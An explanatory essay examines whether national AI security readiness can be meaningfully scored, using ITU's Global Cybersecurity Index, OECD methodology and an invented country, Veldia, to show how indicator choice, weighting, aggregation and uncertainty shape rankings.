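# Can national AI security readiness be meaningfully scored?

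## What a readiness index is and what national AI security readiness covers

A national readiness index summarises, usually in a single number, how well prepared a country is for some kind of harm. Governments, UN bodies and research groups publish such indices for cyberattacks, pandemics and, since 2025, the risks of artificial intelligence. The number is often on a scale from 0 to 100 and published with a ranking of countries.

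The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), for example, gave the United States 76.0 out of 100 for AI safety readiness, the highest score among 40 countries. That number alone doesn't show that the country has passed about three quarters of the laws it needs, that its engineers would stop most attacks on its AI systems, or that it will suffer fewer AI accidents than a country scoring 40. Any one of these could be true of a country while the others were false. In *New perspectives on measuring cybersecurity*, a report for the OECD (an intergovernmental policy organisation), Lange, Lesher and Benoit (2024) write that an index number "has no meaning in and of itself". Its meaning depends on what the builder put into the index and what the reader wants to use it for.

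### The parts of an index

Veldia is an invented country with nine million people, a large banking sector and a tax office that uses an AI assistant to answer the public. Its parliament has passed a law on AI incidents, and its government has opened an AI security institute with eleven staff. A research group wants to score the country's AI security readiness.

The group starts with indicators. An indicator is one measured fact, such as whether Veldia's law obliges hospitals to report attacks on their AI systems. The group then sorts its indicators into pillars, such as "law" or "technical capacity", and scores each pillar separately. Finally, it computes a composite index, which is a single number for Veldia calculated from all the measurements. If the group publishes its ratings side by side without computing a total, it has made a profile, which Lange and colleagues call a dashboard.

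A composite also needs what the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls an underlying model, a view of what readiness consists of and how much each part matters. Economists have such a view for gross domestic product, where they use prices to weigh different goods and services, but no market sets the relative value of a cybercrime law and a night shift of incident responders. The handbook warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and readiness is hard to define well.

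Publishers of readiness indices have long disagreed about whether to combine their findings into scores and rankings. The *Cybersecurity Index of Indices* (2015), a survey by the technology research firm ABI Research, covered several indices that ranked countries and one, the Cyber Readiness Index 2.0, that scored 125 countries without ranking them. It also covered a UN study that described 114 countries without scoring or ranking them.

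### Promises, abilities, attacks and harm

Readiness is the ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from harm, judged before the harm occurs. Most of the difficulty comes from judging it in advance, because nobody can observe Veldia using an ability that no attacker has yet tested. Index builders therefore measure something related and hope it is a good proxy.

The easiest stand-in is what the government has promised. A commitment is a law, strategy, body or pledge that exists on record, whether or not it works. Veldia's incident law is a commitment, and so is its institute, even if the eleven staff have no computers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, measures commitments in its *Global Cybersecurity Index*. The index rests on 83 questions answered yes, partial or no, and the respondent only confirms whether a given measure is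 present. ITU is candid about this limit, referring to commitments throughout its methodology and describing the 2024 edition in the same terms. Other people's summaries are less careful. ABI Research, which helped develop the index, wrote in its 2015 survey that the index looks at countries' level of commitment, but in the next sentence called the result a ranking of cybersecurity readiness.

An exercise, unlike a reading of Veldia's laws, could show whether its incident team can take the tax assistant offline at three on a Sunday morning, work out what the attacker changed, and restore a clean version by Monday. There is some evidence that countries find it easier to write rules than to put them into practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries from public information.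 About two thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only about a fifth had them for risk mitigation and control over how AI systems are deployed. Even the lower figure probably overstates real ability, since the report counted arrangements that could be verified from public documents, without observing them in use.

Exposure is how much a country has that is worth attacking and how much attackers want to attack it. Veldia's banks raise its exposure, and a hostile neighbour would raise it further. Exposure does not measure the quality of Veldia's defences. Outcomes are the incidents and losses the country then suffers, and the time it takes to detect incidents and recover from them.

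Lange and colleagues arrange much of this as a chain. Inputs such as laws, money and staff should lead to outputs, meaning changes in how firms and people behave, and these should lead to outcomes. They write that outcomes are "what ultimately matters" but also the hardest part to measure accurately. Inputs such as laws are easier to look up, which helps explain why index builders tend to focus on them.

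Inferring readiness from outcomes is no safer. Lange and colleagues took European survey data on firms, grouped by country and firm size, and compared protective measures with reported incidents. For each extra percentage point of firms that controlled access to their networks, the share of firms reporting incidents was 0.43 points higher. Access control presumably does not cause break-ins. One explanation is that firms that rely heavily on digital technology have more to attack and also buy more protection. But when the researchers allowed for the share of highly digital firms, the figure fell only to 0.36. When they allowed instead for the share of firms whose own employees handle security, it fell to 0.10, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. Firms with security staff may notice more incidents. So if Veldia reports forty incidents this year and its neighbour reports five,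 Veldia may be a bigger target, have worse defences, or detect more of the incidents that occur.

### AI security, AI safety and readiness to adopt AI

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting a country from attacks that use AI. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems themselves, including harm from accidents, misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer steer or stop a system.

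Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering harm that an adversary intends. By that definition, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic and still insecure, because a hacker can take it over. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" more broadly. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it counts cyberattacks as malicious use.

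Security readiness and safety readiness overlap, but the overlap is manageable if one asks whose ability is in question. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write malicious software and shuts down a Veldian hospital. Security readiness covers whether the hospital could keep treating patients, while safety readiness covers whether anyone could have stopped the chatbot from helping.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety, which is judged against the risk a society will tolerate, from security, which is judged against a policy written by the system's owner. Veldia's tax office could enforce all its access rules and still run an assistant that gives thousands of people ruinous advice. The distinction also matters for scoring. The paper notes that in 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. A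 yes-or-no indicator for having a national AI institute would have stayed the same despite this change.

Within AI security, the most useful map comes from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at Oxford. GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), a set of 59 indicators with no total, separates three ways in which AI bears on a country's cybersecurity:

- **Threat:** attackers use AI to work faster, on a larger scale or with more skill. A caller with a cloned voice talks a Veldian bank clerk into a transfer. This can happen even if Veldia uses no AI at all.
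- **Adoption:** the AI systems that a country takes up have weaknesses of their own. Someone slips false records into the data that trained the tax assistant, and it begins to give wrong answers.
- **Defence:** the country uses AI to protect itself. Veldia's incident team runs a system that flags odd traffic on government networks.

A country can be strong on one of these and weak on another. GCSCC also distinguishes core risks, to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems, from broader ones such as disinformation and deepfakes. None of the 59 indicators deals specifically with loss of control, so meeting all of them would show little about a country's readiness in that part of AI safety.

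"AI readiness" on its own usually means readiness to adopt AI. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess 195 governments in the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Its central question is "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Earlier editions dealt with how ready a government was to implement AI in public services. One of the index's six pillars, resilience, includes preparing for new risks to national safety and security. The others include AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, and the development and diffusion of AI through the economy.

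Adoption readiness is sensible to measure, but raising it can weaken security. If Veldia puts an AI assistant into every ministry, its adoption readiness improves, but anyone who wants to poison or trick an assistant has more targets. Iida and colleagues acknowledge that wider adoption brings challenges of greater scale and severity. Adoption may also bring in skilled staff who help with defence, so the net effect on security could be positive or negative. This exposure varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country in the second group might score low on adoption and have few AI systems to attack, but a caller with a cloned voice can still reach people there.

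| Kind of readiness | What it means for Veldia | A change that would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption readiness | Veldia can put AI to good use | More computing capacity, and AI tools in every ministry |
| AI security readiness | Veldia can protect its AI systems and withstand attacks that use AI | Responders who have rehearsed an attack on the tax assistant |
| AI safety readiness | Veldia can prevent serious harm from AI systems themselves | The staff and legal power to test a risky system and halt its use |

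The bottom row is awkward to score for a country like Veldia. Oxford Insights expects a clearer divide between "model makers", the handful of nations that can build the most advanced AI, and "model takers", which manage its effects. Veldia is a model taker, and much of its safety depends on companies it does not regulate. It is not obvious how much of that safety a *national* score should count.

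### What would make a score meaningful

Three properties matter, and each has a simple test.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. A valid readiness score would rise if Veldia's defences improved, even if none of its documents changed.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later outcomes when other causes are held constant. If two countries are equally rich and equally exposed, the one with the higher score this year should suffer less harm next year.

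Robustness is the degree to which rankings stay the same under reasonable changes in weights and method. If another competent group recomputed the index with different but equally defensible weights, Veldia should rank about the same.

A score can have one of these properties without the others. A count of laws might give a very stable ranking but measure only how much countries legislate. A score that only tracked national wealth might forecast recovery times quite well, because rich countries can pay for repairs, without showing Veldia's ministers how strong their defences are. How much of each property a score needs depends on its use.

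The least demanding use of a readiness index is for a country to diagnose its own readiness. According to Cybil Portal's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* page, the Oxford tool can help countries at an early stage see what to consider as adoption begins, and help advanced adopters find gaps and monitor progress. For this, each indicator has to be valid and specific enough to act on, and assessors have to apply it the same way each year. Ideally, there is also evidence that the laws and activities being counted work, which Lange and colleagues want for any that go into a dashboard. This use doesn't require comparison with other countries. It doesn't really require a total score either, because if Veldia moves from 61 to 64, the minister still has to look at the individual pillars to find out why.

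Comparing countries also requires a robust ranking and equally good evidence for every country, which is seldom available. Iida and colleagues placed China 8th in their 2025 index, up from 23rd a year earlier. They attribute the rise to a growing evidence base and think complete evidence would put China higher still, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a change in what researchers could observe. A fair comparison also has to account for how exposed each country is. Defences that are adequate for a less exposed neighbour may be far from adequate for Veldia and its banks, so two countries with equal ability are not necessarily equally ready.

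A readiness index is hardest to build when it is meant to predict harm. The builders have to set the scores before the harm occurs, follow enough countries for long enough, and separate the effect of readiness from the effects of wealth, exposure and the habit of reporting incidents. They also have to estimate how much less harm a higher score brings. Without that estimate, knowing that one country scores 76 and another 66 is of little use to an insurer or a finance ministry.

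People who accept all of this still disagree about what to publish. Some want a single score, because they believe it can capture something real and that it gets the attention of the media and policymakers. Others would publish only a detailed profile, because the weights behind any total are arbitrary. A third group would not score national readiness at all, arguing that nobody can observe it well enough in advance and that governments will chase whatever number is published.

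## How an index turns facts about a country into a score

Most builders of country indices follow some version of the ten-step method in a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The steps run from defining what to measure to drawing the final chart, and the arithmetic is mostly averaging. But competent people would choose differently at nearly every step, and some of those choices decide which of two countries scores higher. The OECD accepts that an index "owes more to the craftsmanship of the modeller" than to agreed scientific rules.

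ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) is a useful example to follow through the steps because it covers 194 countries and describes its method in fair detail.

### Choosing indicators and collecting data

Ideally, a builder decides what is worth measuring and then looks for data. In practice, builders compromise because nobody collects comparable figures on some things, such as how fast governments can take a compromised AI system offline. Builders can also easily mix inputs with outputs. The OECD gives the example of an innovation index that combines research spending with the number of new products. A country that spent heavily on research but produced nothing new would still do well on half of that index. Similarly, if Veldia's index added the security budget to the speed of recovery, an expensive but ineffective agency would raise the score. A raw count of trained responders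 favours large countries, so the builder has to divide it by population or a similar measure of size.

ITU took the index's five pillars (legal, technical, organisational, capacity-development and cooperation measures) from its Global Cybersecurity Agenda, an older framework for international cooperation. The pillars contain 20 indicators, which combine the answers to 83 questions, one of them unscored. The index therefore started from a plan for what governments should work on together rather than from evidence about which measures stop attacks.

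ITU asks each government to nominate a contact person, who fills in the questionnaire and attaches evidence such as a link, a document or a photo. According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), 172 countries nominated someone and 152 sent answers. One relevant piece of evidence is enough for full marks on a question. ITU's team checks the evidence, goes back to the country if something is missing, and asks it to approve the corrected version. For the other 42 countries, the team searched public sources, sent each government a draft, and used its own findings if the government didn't reply.

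ITU keeps the evidence confidential and doesn't let one country dispute another's score. This presumably makes governments more willing to share internal drafts, but it also prevents outsiders from rescoring Veldia from the same documents to check the result. The checks require a lot of judgement. ITU's list of hard cases includes laws that may be less enforceable in one country than similar laws in another, and joint statements by two governments, which may or may not count as agreements. The 82 scored questions share 100 points, so an average question is worth about 1.2 points. A ruling of "partial" instead of "yes" lowers the score by about 0.6 points, and ten such rulings would lower it by about six.

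### Filling the gaps

International datasets usually have missing values, and the right way to fill one depends on why it is missing. If a Veldian clerk lost a form, the average of similar countries is a fair guess at the missing answer. But if the countries with the worst backups decline to answer a question about backups, the average of the countries that did answer is too high, and using it to fill the gaps inflates the scores of those that didn't. The OECD gives the example of income, which rich households are less likely to report. No statistical test can detect this kind of gap, so the index builder needs outside knowledge of why the data are missing.

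A government's silence about security can be ambiguous. It may say nothing about its incident team because it has none, or because it doesn't want attackers to know what the team can do.

The builder can drop the incomplete cases, enter a single estimate for each missing value, or enter several plausible estimates and compute the index with each. Only the last method shows how much the total depends on the estimates. Suppose the backup indicator carries a tenth of the total weight, and plausible values for Veldia are 35, 55 and 80. Veldia's total then varies by 4.5 points. If the builder enters only 55, the published total will look as reliable as one based on real answers. The statisticians Dempster and Rubin, whom the OECD quotes, called filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous" because it lulls people into believing that the data are complete.

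ITU uses a simpler rule, scoring a question 0 if the country supplies no evidence and desk research finds none. This is reasonable for commitments, since a cybercrime law that nobody can find has little effect. The rule would be much harder to defend in an index of AI security capability, where a 0 could mean that a country has no team or that it does not publicize the one it has.

### Putting different units on one scale

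Veldia's incident team has 40 responders and needs 29 hours to restore the tax assistant. Adding 40 people to 29 hours is meaningless, so the builder first has to normalise, which means converting indicators with different units to a common scale, usually 0 to 100. The most common method is called min-max:

score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among all the countries. For something like recovery time, where less is better, the top of the fraction becomes max − x. If recovery times range from 4 to 104 hours, Veldia's time of 29 hours gives a score of 100 × (104 − 29) / (104 − 4) = 75.

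If another country took 1,004 hours, Veldia's score would jump to 97.5, though its engineers are no faster than before. The others in the original group would also score between 90 and 100, so the indicator would barely distinguish between the original countries. This is why the OECD wants index builders to examine extreme values before normalising the data.

Another option is to score each country by its position in the field. The OECD illustrates this with bands based on percentiles, where the 85th percentile is the value that 85% of countries fall below:

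| Position among all countries | Score |
|---|---|
| Below the 15th percentile | 0 |
| 15th to 25th | 20 |
| 25th to 65th | 40 |
| 65th to 85th | 60 |
| 85th to 95th | 80 |
| 95th or above | 100 |

One extremely slow country can no longer distort the other countries' scores, but the bands discard a lot of information. Two fifths of all countries score 40. A country gains 20 points by moving from the 64th percentile to the 66th, but nothing by climbing from the 26th to the 64th. Because the bands depend on rank, scores also stay the same if every country improves by the same amount.

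Builders can also standardise an indicator by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). Unlike min-max, this gives every indicator the same spread.

ITU avoids most of these problems by giving each answer a fixed value of 1 for yes, 0.5 for partial or in progress, or 0 for no. Outliers are impossible on this scale. The half point is still a judgement, because a draft law counts as half a law in force regardless of what it covers or how likely it is to pass.

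### Choosing the weights

A weight is the share of the total that the builder assigns to an indicator or pillar. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Most builders avoid arguing over weights by making them equal, but that can mean equal indicators or equal pillars, and the two give different results when pillars have different numbers of indicators. Suppose Veldia's index has twelve indicators on law and three on technical capacity. If all fifteen indicators weigh the same, law makes up 80% of the total. If the two pillars weigh the same, each technical indicator counts four times as much as each legal one.

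ITU fixes each of its five pillars at 20 points out of 100 and asks experts to set the weights inside the pillars. Each expert divides a set number of points among the indicators in a group, and ITU averages the results. Because the pillar weights are fixed, no expert can give the technical pillar twice the weight of the cooperation pillar.

For the 2024 edition, ITU enlarged its expert group from 88 people to 140. About 90% worked for governments or regulators, 6% for universities, 2% for civil society and 2% for companies. Members gave weights only for pillars in which they had expertise, so the panel for any one pillar could be smaller than 140.

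So the people who decide how much each government activity should count in a score of governments are mostly officials. A single expert has little influence, though. If thirty experts weight a group of indicators and one of them raises a favourite from 10 points to 40, the average rises by one point. ITU also withheld the weights from countries while they were answering the questions. But averaging doesn't remove an opinion that most officials share. If officials as a group value strategies and agencies more than the engineers who clean up after attacks do, the weights will reflect that.

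The OECD recommends budget allocation for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people dividing points among many more start to contradict themselves. Experts may also give points to whatever they think governments are neglecting rather than to what matters most. ITU expects the averages from a large enough group to move towards the middle. If so, a bigger panel mainly makes the weights more equal.

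To show how much the method can matter, the OECD re-weighted the Technology Achievement Index, a UN measure, in five ways, with the same data for the same 23 countries each time. Besides equal weights and budget allocation it used factor analysis, which derives weights from the correlations between indicators, and a procedure in which experts compare indicators two at a time. It also used a "benefit of the doubt" method, which gives each country the weights that suit it best. The ranks of five countries came out as follows:

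| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |

Finland ranks first under every weighting method, though under "benefit of the doubt" it ties with the United States and Sweden. Norway can rank 5th or 16th, depending on the method. South Korea ranks second when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs, because they give more than 20% each to technology exports and university enrolment in technical subjects, and Korea is strong in both.

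### Combining the scores

The most common way to combine weighted scores is the arithmetic mean, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The main alternative is the geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With scores x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1:

arithmetic mean = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + …

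geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …

Consider two countries. Country A has excellent laws and poor implementation, while Country B is mediocre at both. With equal weights, their totals are:

| | Laws | Implementation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 52 |
| Country B | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The two means produce different winners from the same facts and weights because they differ in how they allow compensation, where a high score on one item offsets a low score on another. In an arithmetic mean with equal weights, each point gained on one item offsets a point lost on another. Country A wins because its 32-point lead on laws exceeds its 28-point deficit on implementation. The geometric mean depends on ratios instead. A's score for laws is 1.55 times B's, but B's score for implementation is 1.93 times A's, so B wins.

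A small change in the weights would also reverse Country A's lead under the arithmetic mean. If w is the weight on laws, A's total is 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w. B's total is 58 whatever the weights, so the two tie when w is 28/60, or about 0.47. A panel that gave laws 45% of the weight instead of 50% would put B first. Under the geometric mean, A leads only if the weight on laws is more than 0.60.

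The choice of mean also affects how much a government gains from improving. Suppose Country A can raise either its laws score from 90 to 100 or its implementation score from 30 to 40. With the arithmetic mean, either change adds 5 points to the overall score. With the geometric mean, improving laws adds about 3 points and improving implementation adds about 8. The OECD points out that a country therefore has more reason to work on its weak areas under the geometric mean.

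However, the geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near 0. A single 0 makes the total 0, and min-max normalisation gives a 0 to the lowest-ranked country on each indicator. Index builders therefore have to set a minimum score above 0, and their choice of minimum affects the totals.

Which mean suits readiness depends on how its parts work together. An arithmetic mean assumes that each part contributes separately, so a better law adds the same number of points whether or not anyone enforces it. The OECD gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying air pollutants together stunt plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Security measures often depend on each other too. A duty to report AI incidents does little for Veldia if nobody reads the reports. This seems a good argument against using the arithmetic mean to combine laws and implementation. The argument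 is weaker for things that can replace each other, such as training existing staff and hiring people who already have the skills.

ITU uses the arithmetic mean because it is easier to understand, and acknowledges that a country can make up for a poor area by doing well elsewhere. Each pillar score is 20 times the weighted average of the answers in that pillar, and the total is the sum of the five. A country with full marks on four pillars and a quarter of the marks on the technical pillar would get 20 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 5 = 85, just enough for ITU's second-highest group, "advancing". A geometric mean of the same five pillars would give it 76 and put it in the group below.

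A builder can also rule out compensation. One method, which goes back to the 18th-century French thinker Condorcet, compares countries two at a time and counts how many indicators favour each. The size of a lead doesn't count, so a country cannot use a huge lead on laws to make up for low scores elsewhere. But the comparisons can run in a circle, so that no country comes first. In an example the OECD adapts from Condorcet, 33 of 60 indicators favour country *a* over *b*, 42 favour *b* over *c*, and 35 favour *c* over *a*.

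### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Suppose every country in an index has a cybercrime law, and the index gives this law half the total weight. Despite its weight, the law has no effect on the ranking, because every country gets the same 50 points for it. Their order depends entirely on the other half of the score.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose a way to measure the influence that an indicator really has. They use the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For an indicator x and a total y, it is

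S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

To compute it, plot every country's total against its score on the indicator and draw the curve that gives the average total at each score. S is the share of the variation in totals that the curve accounts for. It is 0 if the average total is the same at every score, and 1 if the indicator alone fixes the total. When the indicators are uncorrelated and the index is an arithmetic mean, the formula becomes

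Sᵢ = wᵢ² × vᵢ / (w₁² × v₁ + w₂² × v₂ + …)

where vᵢ is the variance of indicator i, the square of its standard deviation. For the cybercrime law that every country has, v is 0, and so is S.

Less extreme cases can be nearly as lopsided. Suppose an index gives half its weight to laws and half to security exercises, and the standard deviation of countries' scores is 5 points for laws and 25 for exercises. Laws then account for only 4% of the variation in total scores. Raising their weight to 80% would increase that share to 39%.

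Of the 194 countries in ITU's index, 177 have or are preparing at least one regulation on data protection, privacy or breach notification, while 94 reported strategies and initiatives to protect children online. If an index used one yes-or-no question for each of these facts, with equal weights and no correlation between any of its questions, the child protection question would account for about three times as much of the variance in total scores as the data protection question. That wouldn't make it three times as important for security. A protection that nearly every country has can do little to separate them in a ranking, even though it may be the most valuable of all.

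Correlation between indicators also affects how much each one influences the score. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights and equal spreads. Suppose professors who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. S is then 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and 0.23 for publications. (These add up to more than 1 because the values overlap when indicators are correlated.) A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts about three times as much as publications, despite the equal weights.

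In published indices, too, an indicator's weight can differ from its influence on the score. In the UN's Human Development Index for 2009, the weights ran from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for life expectancy and income. Paruolo and colleagues found that S was between 0.78 and 0.84 for all four indicators, because they rise and fall together across countries. In such a case, they write, the weights are "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two pillars had the same weight, but S was 0.67 for one and 0.09 for the other, because of negative correlations among the pillars. This mismatch can be avoided. In the 2010 edition of the Human Development Index, three pillars had equal weights and nearly equal influence.

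Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, rescaled the values of S so that they add up to 1 and a reader can compare them directly with the weights. They looked at the Resource Governance Index, which rates the transparency of oil, gas and mining in 58 countries, and the Good Country Index, which rates what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world. These were some of the largest gaps:

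| Index | Component | Stated weight | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 0.400 | 0.303 |
| Resource Governance Index | Safeguards and quality controls | 0.200 | 0.276 |
| Good Country Index | Culture | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 0.143 | 0.017 |

Adjusting the weights can't always give each component its intended influence. In four of the five indices that Paruolo and colleagues tested, this would have required negative weights, which take points away from countries for doing better. Becker and colleagues had the same problem with the Resource Governance Index. When they allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight ended up on reporting practices. Re-weighting the Good Country Index moved Ireland from first place to 21st and lifted Sudan by 86 places. They don't suggest adopting such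 weights blindly, but the exercise helps show which components can be distinguished in the data.

If countries with good laws also tend to have good responders and frequent exercises, most reasonable weights will give a similar ranking. Such strong correlation makes the index robust, which is desirable, but it also means the builder can't claim that the ranking reflects the priorities chosen by 140 experts.

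### Testing how firm a ranking is

An uncertainty analysis recomputes an index many times, with different reasonable choices each time, and records how far each country moves. A sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices caused the movement. According to the OECD, the builder should ideally vary the indicators, the estimates for missing data, the normalisation, the weights and the method of combining the indicators.

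A robust index can still measure the wrong thing. The OECD therefore suggests that builders also start from the available indicators and ask what they would measure well, and whether that is worth knowing.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports tests of its weights and its method of averaging. Moving its two largest category weights by five percentage points left the rank correlation with the original order above 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean gave a correlation of 0.98 and moved jurisdictions by an average of 1.13 places. These small changes had reassuringly little effect on the ranking. A more extreme test, which put 30% of the weight on each of two categories and 10% on each of the other four, still gave a correlation of 0.96, but ten jurisdictions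 changed tier. The correlation for a whole list can therefore stay high even when a result that matters to a particular government, such as its tier, changes.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries' activity in AI, lets users set the weights. This is an honest way to treat a value judgement, and it gives readers a rough test of how robust a ranking is. If a country stays third under every set of weights the reader finds reasonable, its rank probably doesn't depend on the choice of weights. But changing the weights does not test the data, the normalisation or the choice of mean. And where indicators are strongly correlated, the ranking will barely move even if the reader gives one of them much more weight.

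Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one country scores at least as high as another on every pillar, and higher on at least one, it ranks ahead under any positive weights. If each country leads on some pillar, as Countries A and B do, their order depends on the weights. Comparing countries this way gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Bruggemann and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the top eleven countries in the Global Cybersecurity Index. It makes sense to use it there because two countries with 95 points out of 100 may have lost their five points in different pillars, in which case their order depends on the weights.

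ITU no longer publishes ranks. Its member states instructed it to move to tiers, and it gives as one advantage that the differences between scores can be very narrow and contain some error. The 2024 edition, whose scores ITU says do not indicate how secure a country is, has five tiers:

| Tier | Name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-modelling | 95 to 100 |
| 2 | Advancing | 85 to under 95 |
| 3 | Establishing | 55 to under 85 |
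| 4 | Evolving | 20 to under 55 |
| 5 | Building | Under 20 |

ITU considered defining the tiers by position instead, with the top 10% of countries in the first tier, the next 20% in the second, and so on. It chose fixed cut-offs, which mainly compare a country with its own past, but the top tier may fill up as countries improve. Narrow differences still matter at the edges of the tiers. A country with 84.9 points shares a tier with one that has 55 but is a tier below one that has 85, and a single ruling on a borderline answer could account for that 0.1-point gap. A country can also change tiers without doing anything, because ITU changes some questions and weights between editions.

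A thorough uncertainty analysis would let the builder publish more than a rank or a tier for each country. The builder could also report the range of ranks and scores the country gets in, say, 90% of the recalculations, how often it beats the countries ranked next to it, and which of the builder's choices affects its position most.

Suppose reasonable people would put anywhere from 30% to 70% of the weight on laws, with every value in that range equally likely, and that half would use the arithmetic mean and half the geometric mean. Country B scores 58 in every run, while Country A scores anywhere from 42 to 72. Country A beats Country B in 58% of the runs with the arithmetic mean and 25% of the runs with the geometric mean, or about 42% overall. A table that listed Country A first with 60 points and Country B second with 58 would therefore show the less likely order.

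## The case for a single published score

Index builders know about most of these problems and publish totals anyway. The OECD wrote in 2003 that composite indicators had "many deficiencies", but it expected people to keep developing them because they were useful (quoted in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, 2022). The handbook by the OECD and the European Commission calls people who favour a total "aggregators", a term it takes from the economist Andrew Sharpe.

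Applied to readiness, the argument for a single score runs roughly as follows. Readiness has too many parts for a decision-maker to weigh unaided. Somebody has to weigh them, and a published rule is easier to criticise than a private impression. Repeating the score every few years shows which governments have let their readiness decline. A single number also reaches people who would never open a long report.

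### Weighing dozens of ratings

For the 2024 edition of its index, ITU received over 30,000 web links and over 1,000 PDFs. No minister will read even her own country's share of this material. Better-organized collections are also long. Lani's *Building cyber resilience* counts 49 indicators for 154 countries in the National Cyber Security Index, published by the e-Governance Academy in Estonia, or more than 7,500 separate ratings. Lange and colleagues, who see merit in both indices and dashboards, accept that a dashboard takes effort to use and that less informed readers may struggle to tell which indicators matter.

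One objection to a single score is that a reader who can't weigh the parts also can't tell whether the index builder weighed them well. A total can also hide the one fact she needs. Veldia might score 72 and still have no way to restore its tax assistant after an attack. The European Commission and OECD handbook itself lists as a drawback of composite scores that they can disguise serious failings.

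Aggregators can reply that readers will weigh the parts anyway, and less well than an index builder would. A minister with 49 ratings in front of her judges by five or six of them, quite possibly the ones her own department is good at. A builder can also publish the total alongside the detail, as ITU does with the pillar scores in its country profiles. This reply seems right for ministers, journalists and others who would otherwise skim. It is much weaker for the officials who run Veldia's defences, because their job is to know the parts.

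### Putting the judgement where people can attack it

Donors, insurers and foreign ministries routinely compare countries, mostly by reputation and a few conversations, which nobody can audit. If a builder publishes a formula, a critic who thinks laws get too much weight can change the weight and see which countries' rankings change. Researchers needed the Human Development Index's published weights and data to show that its weights were largely cosmetic.

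Lange and colleagues are less impressed by the openness of such rules. They argue that a builder's judgements are hard to justify even in the open, and that builders often present equal weights as neutral when they aren't. Seeing the formula is also of limited use to critics who can't see the evidence behind the scores. ITU publishes its questions and scores, and its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) promises to put the experts' average weights on its website too. But the evidence from each country stays confidential, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

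The National Cyber Security Index is the best example for supporters of a single score. The academy behind it is a joint initiative of the Estonian government, the Open Society Institute and the UN Development Programme. It piloted the index in 2016. Lani, who leads the work, says more than 100 contributors now provide data. For each indicator, the academy publishes a criterion, the kinds of document it accepts, the number of points available and the evidence it found for each country. A country that meets the criterion gets the points, and the academy reports its total as a percentage of the maximum.

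Here is how e-Governance Academy (2026) scored Germany on cybersecurity policy in August 2026, when the country earned 9 points out of 15:

| Indicator | Points | Evidence listed |
|---|---|---|
| High-level leadership | 3 of 3 | An interior ministry web page and the law on the federal information security office |
| A body responsible for developing policy | 0 of 3 | None |
| A regular format for coordinating policy | 3 of 3 | The National Cyber Security Council |
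| A national strategy | 3 of 3 | The 2021 strategy |
| An action plan to carry out the strategy | 0 of 3 | None |

Anyone can dispute the scores in this table. The academy gave Germany full marks for leadership because the interior ministry is responsible for cybersecurity within the federal government, and a German official might argue that the same ministry obviously develops the policy. That argument could fail, since the academy wants a specifically designated entity with a lead role, but both sides can point to the same criterion and documents. The official can also see how to earn the three missing points for the action plan. If the government can't release the plan itself, the academy will accept a press release or the minutes of a government session.

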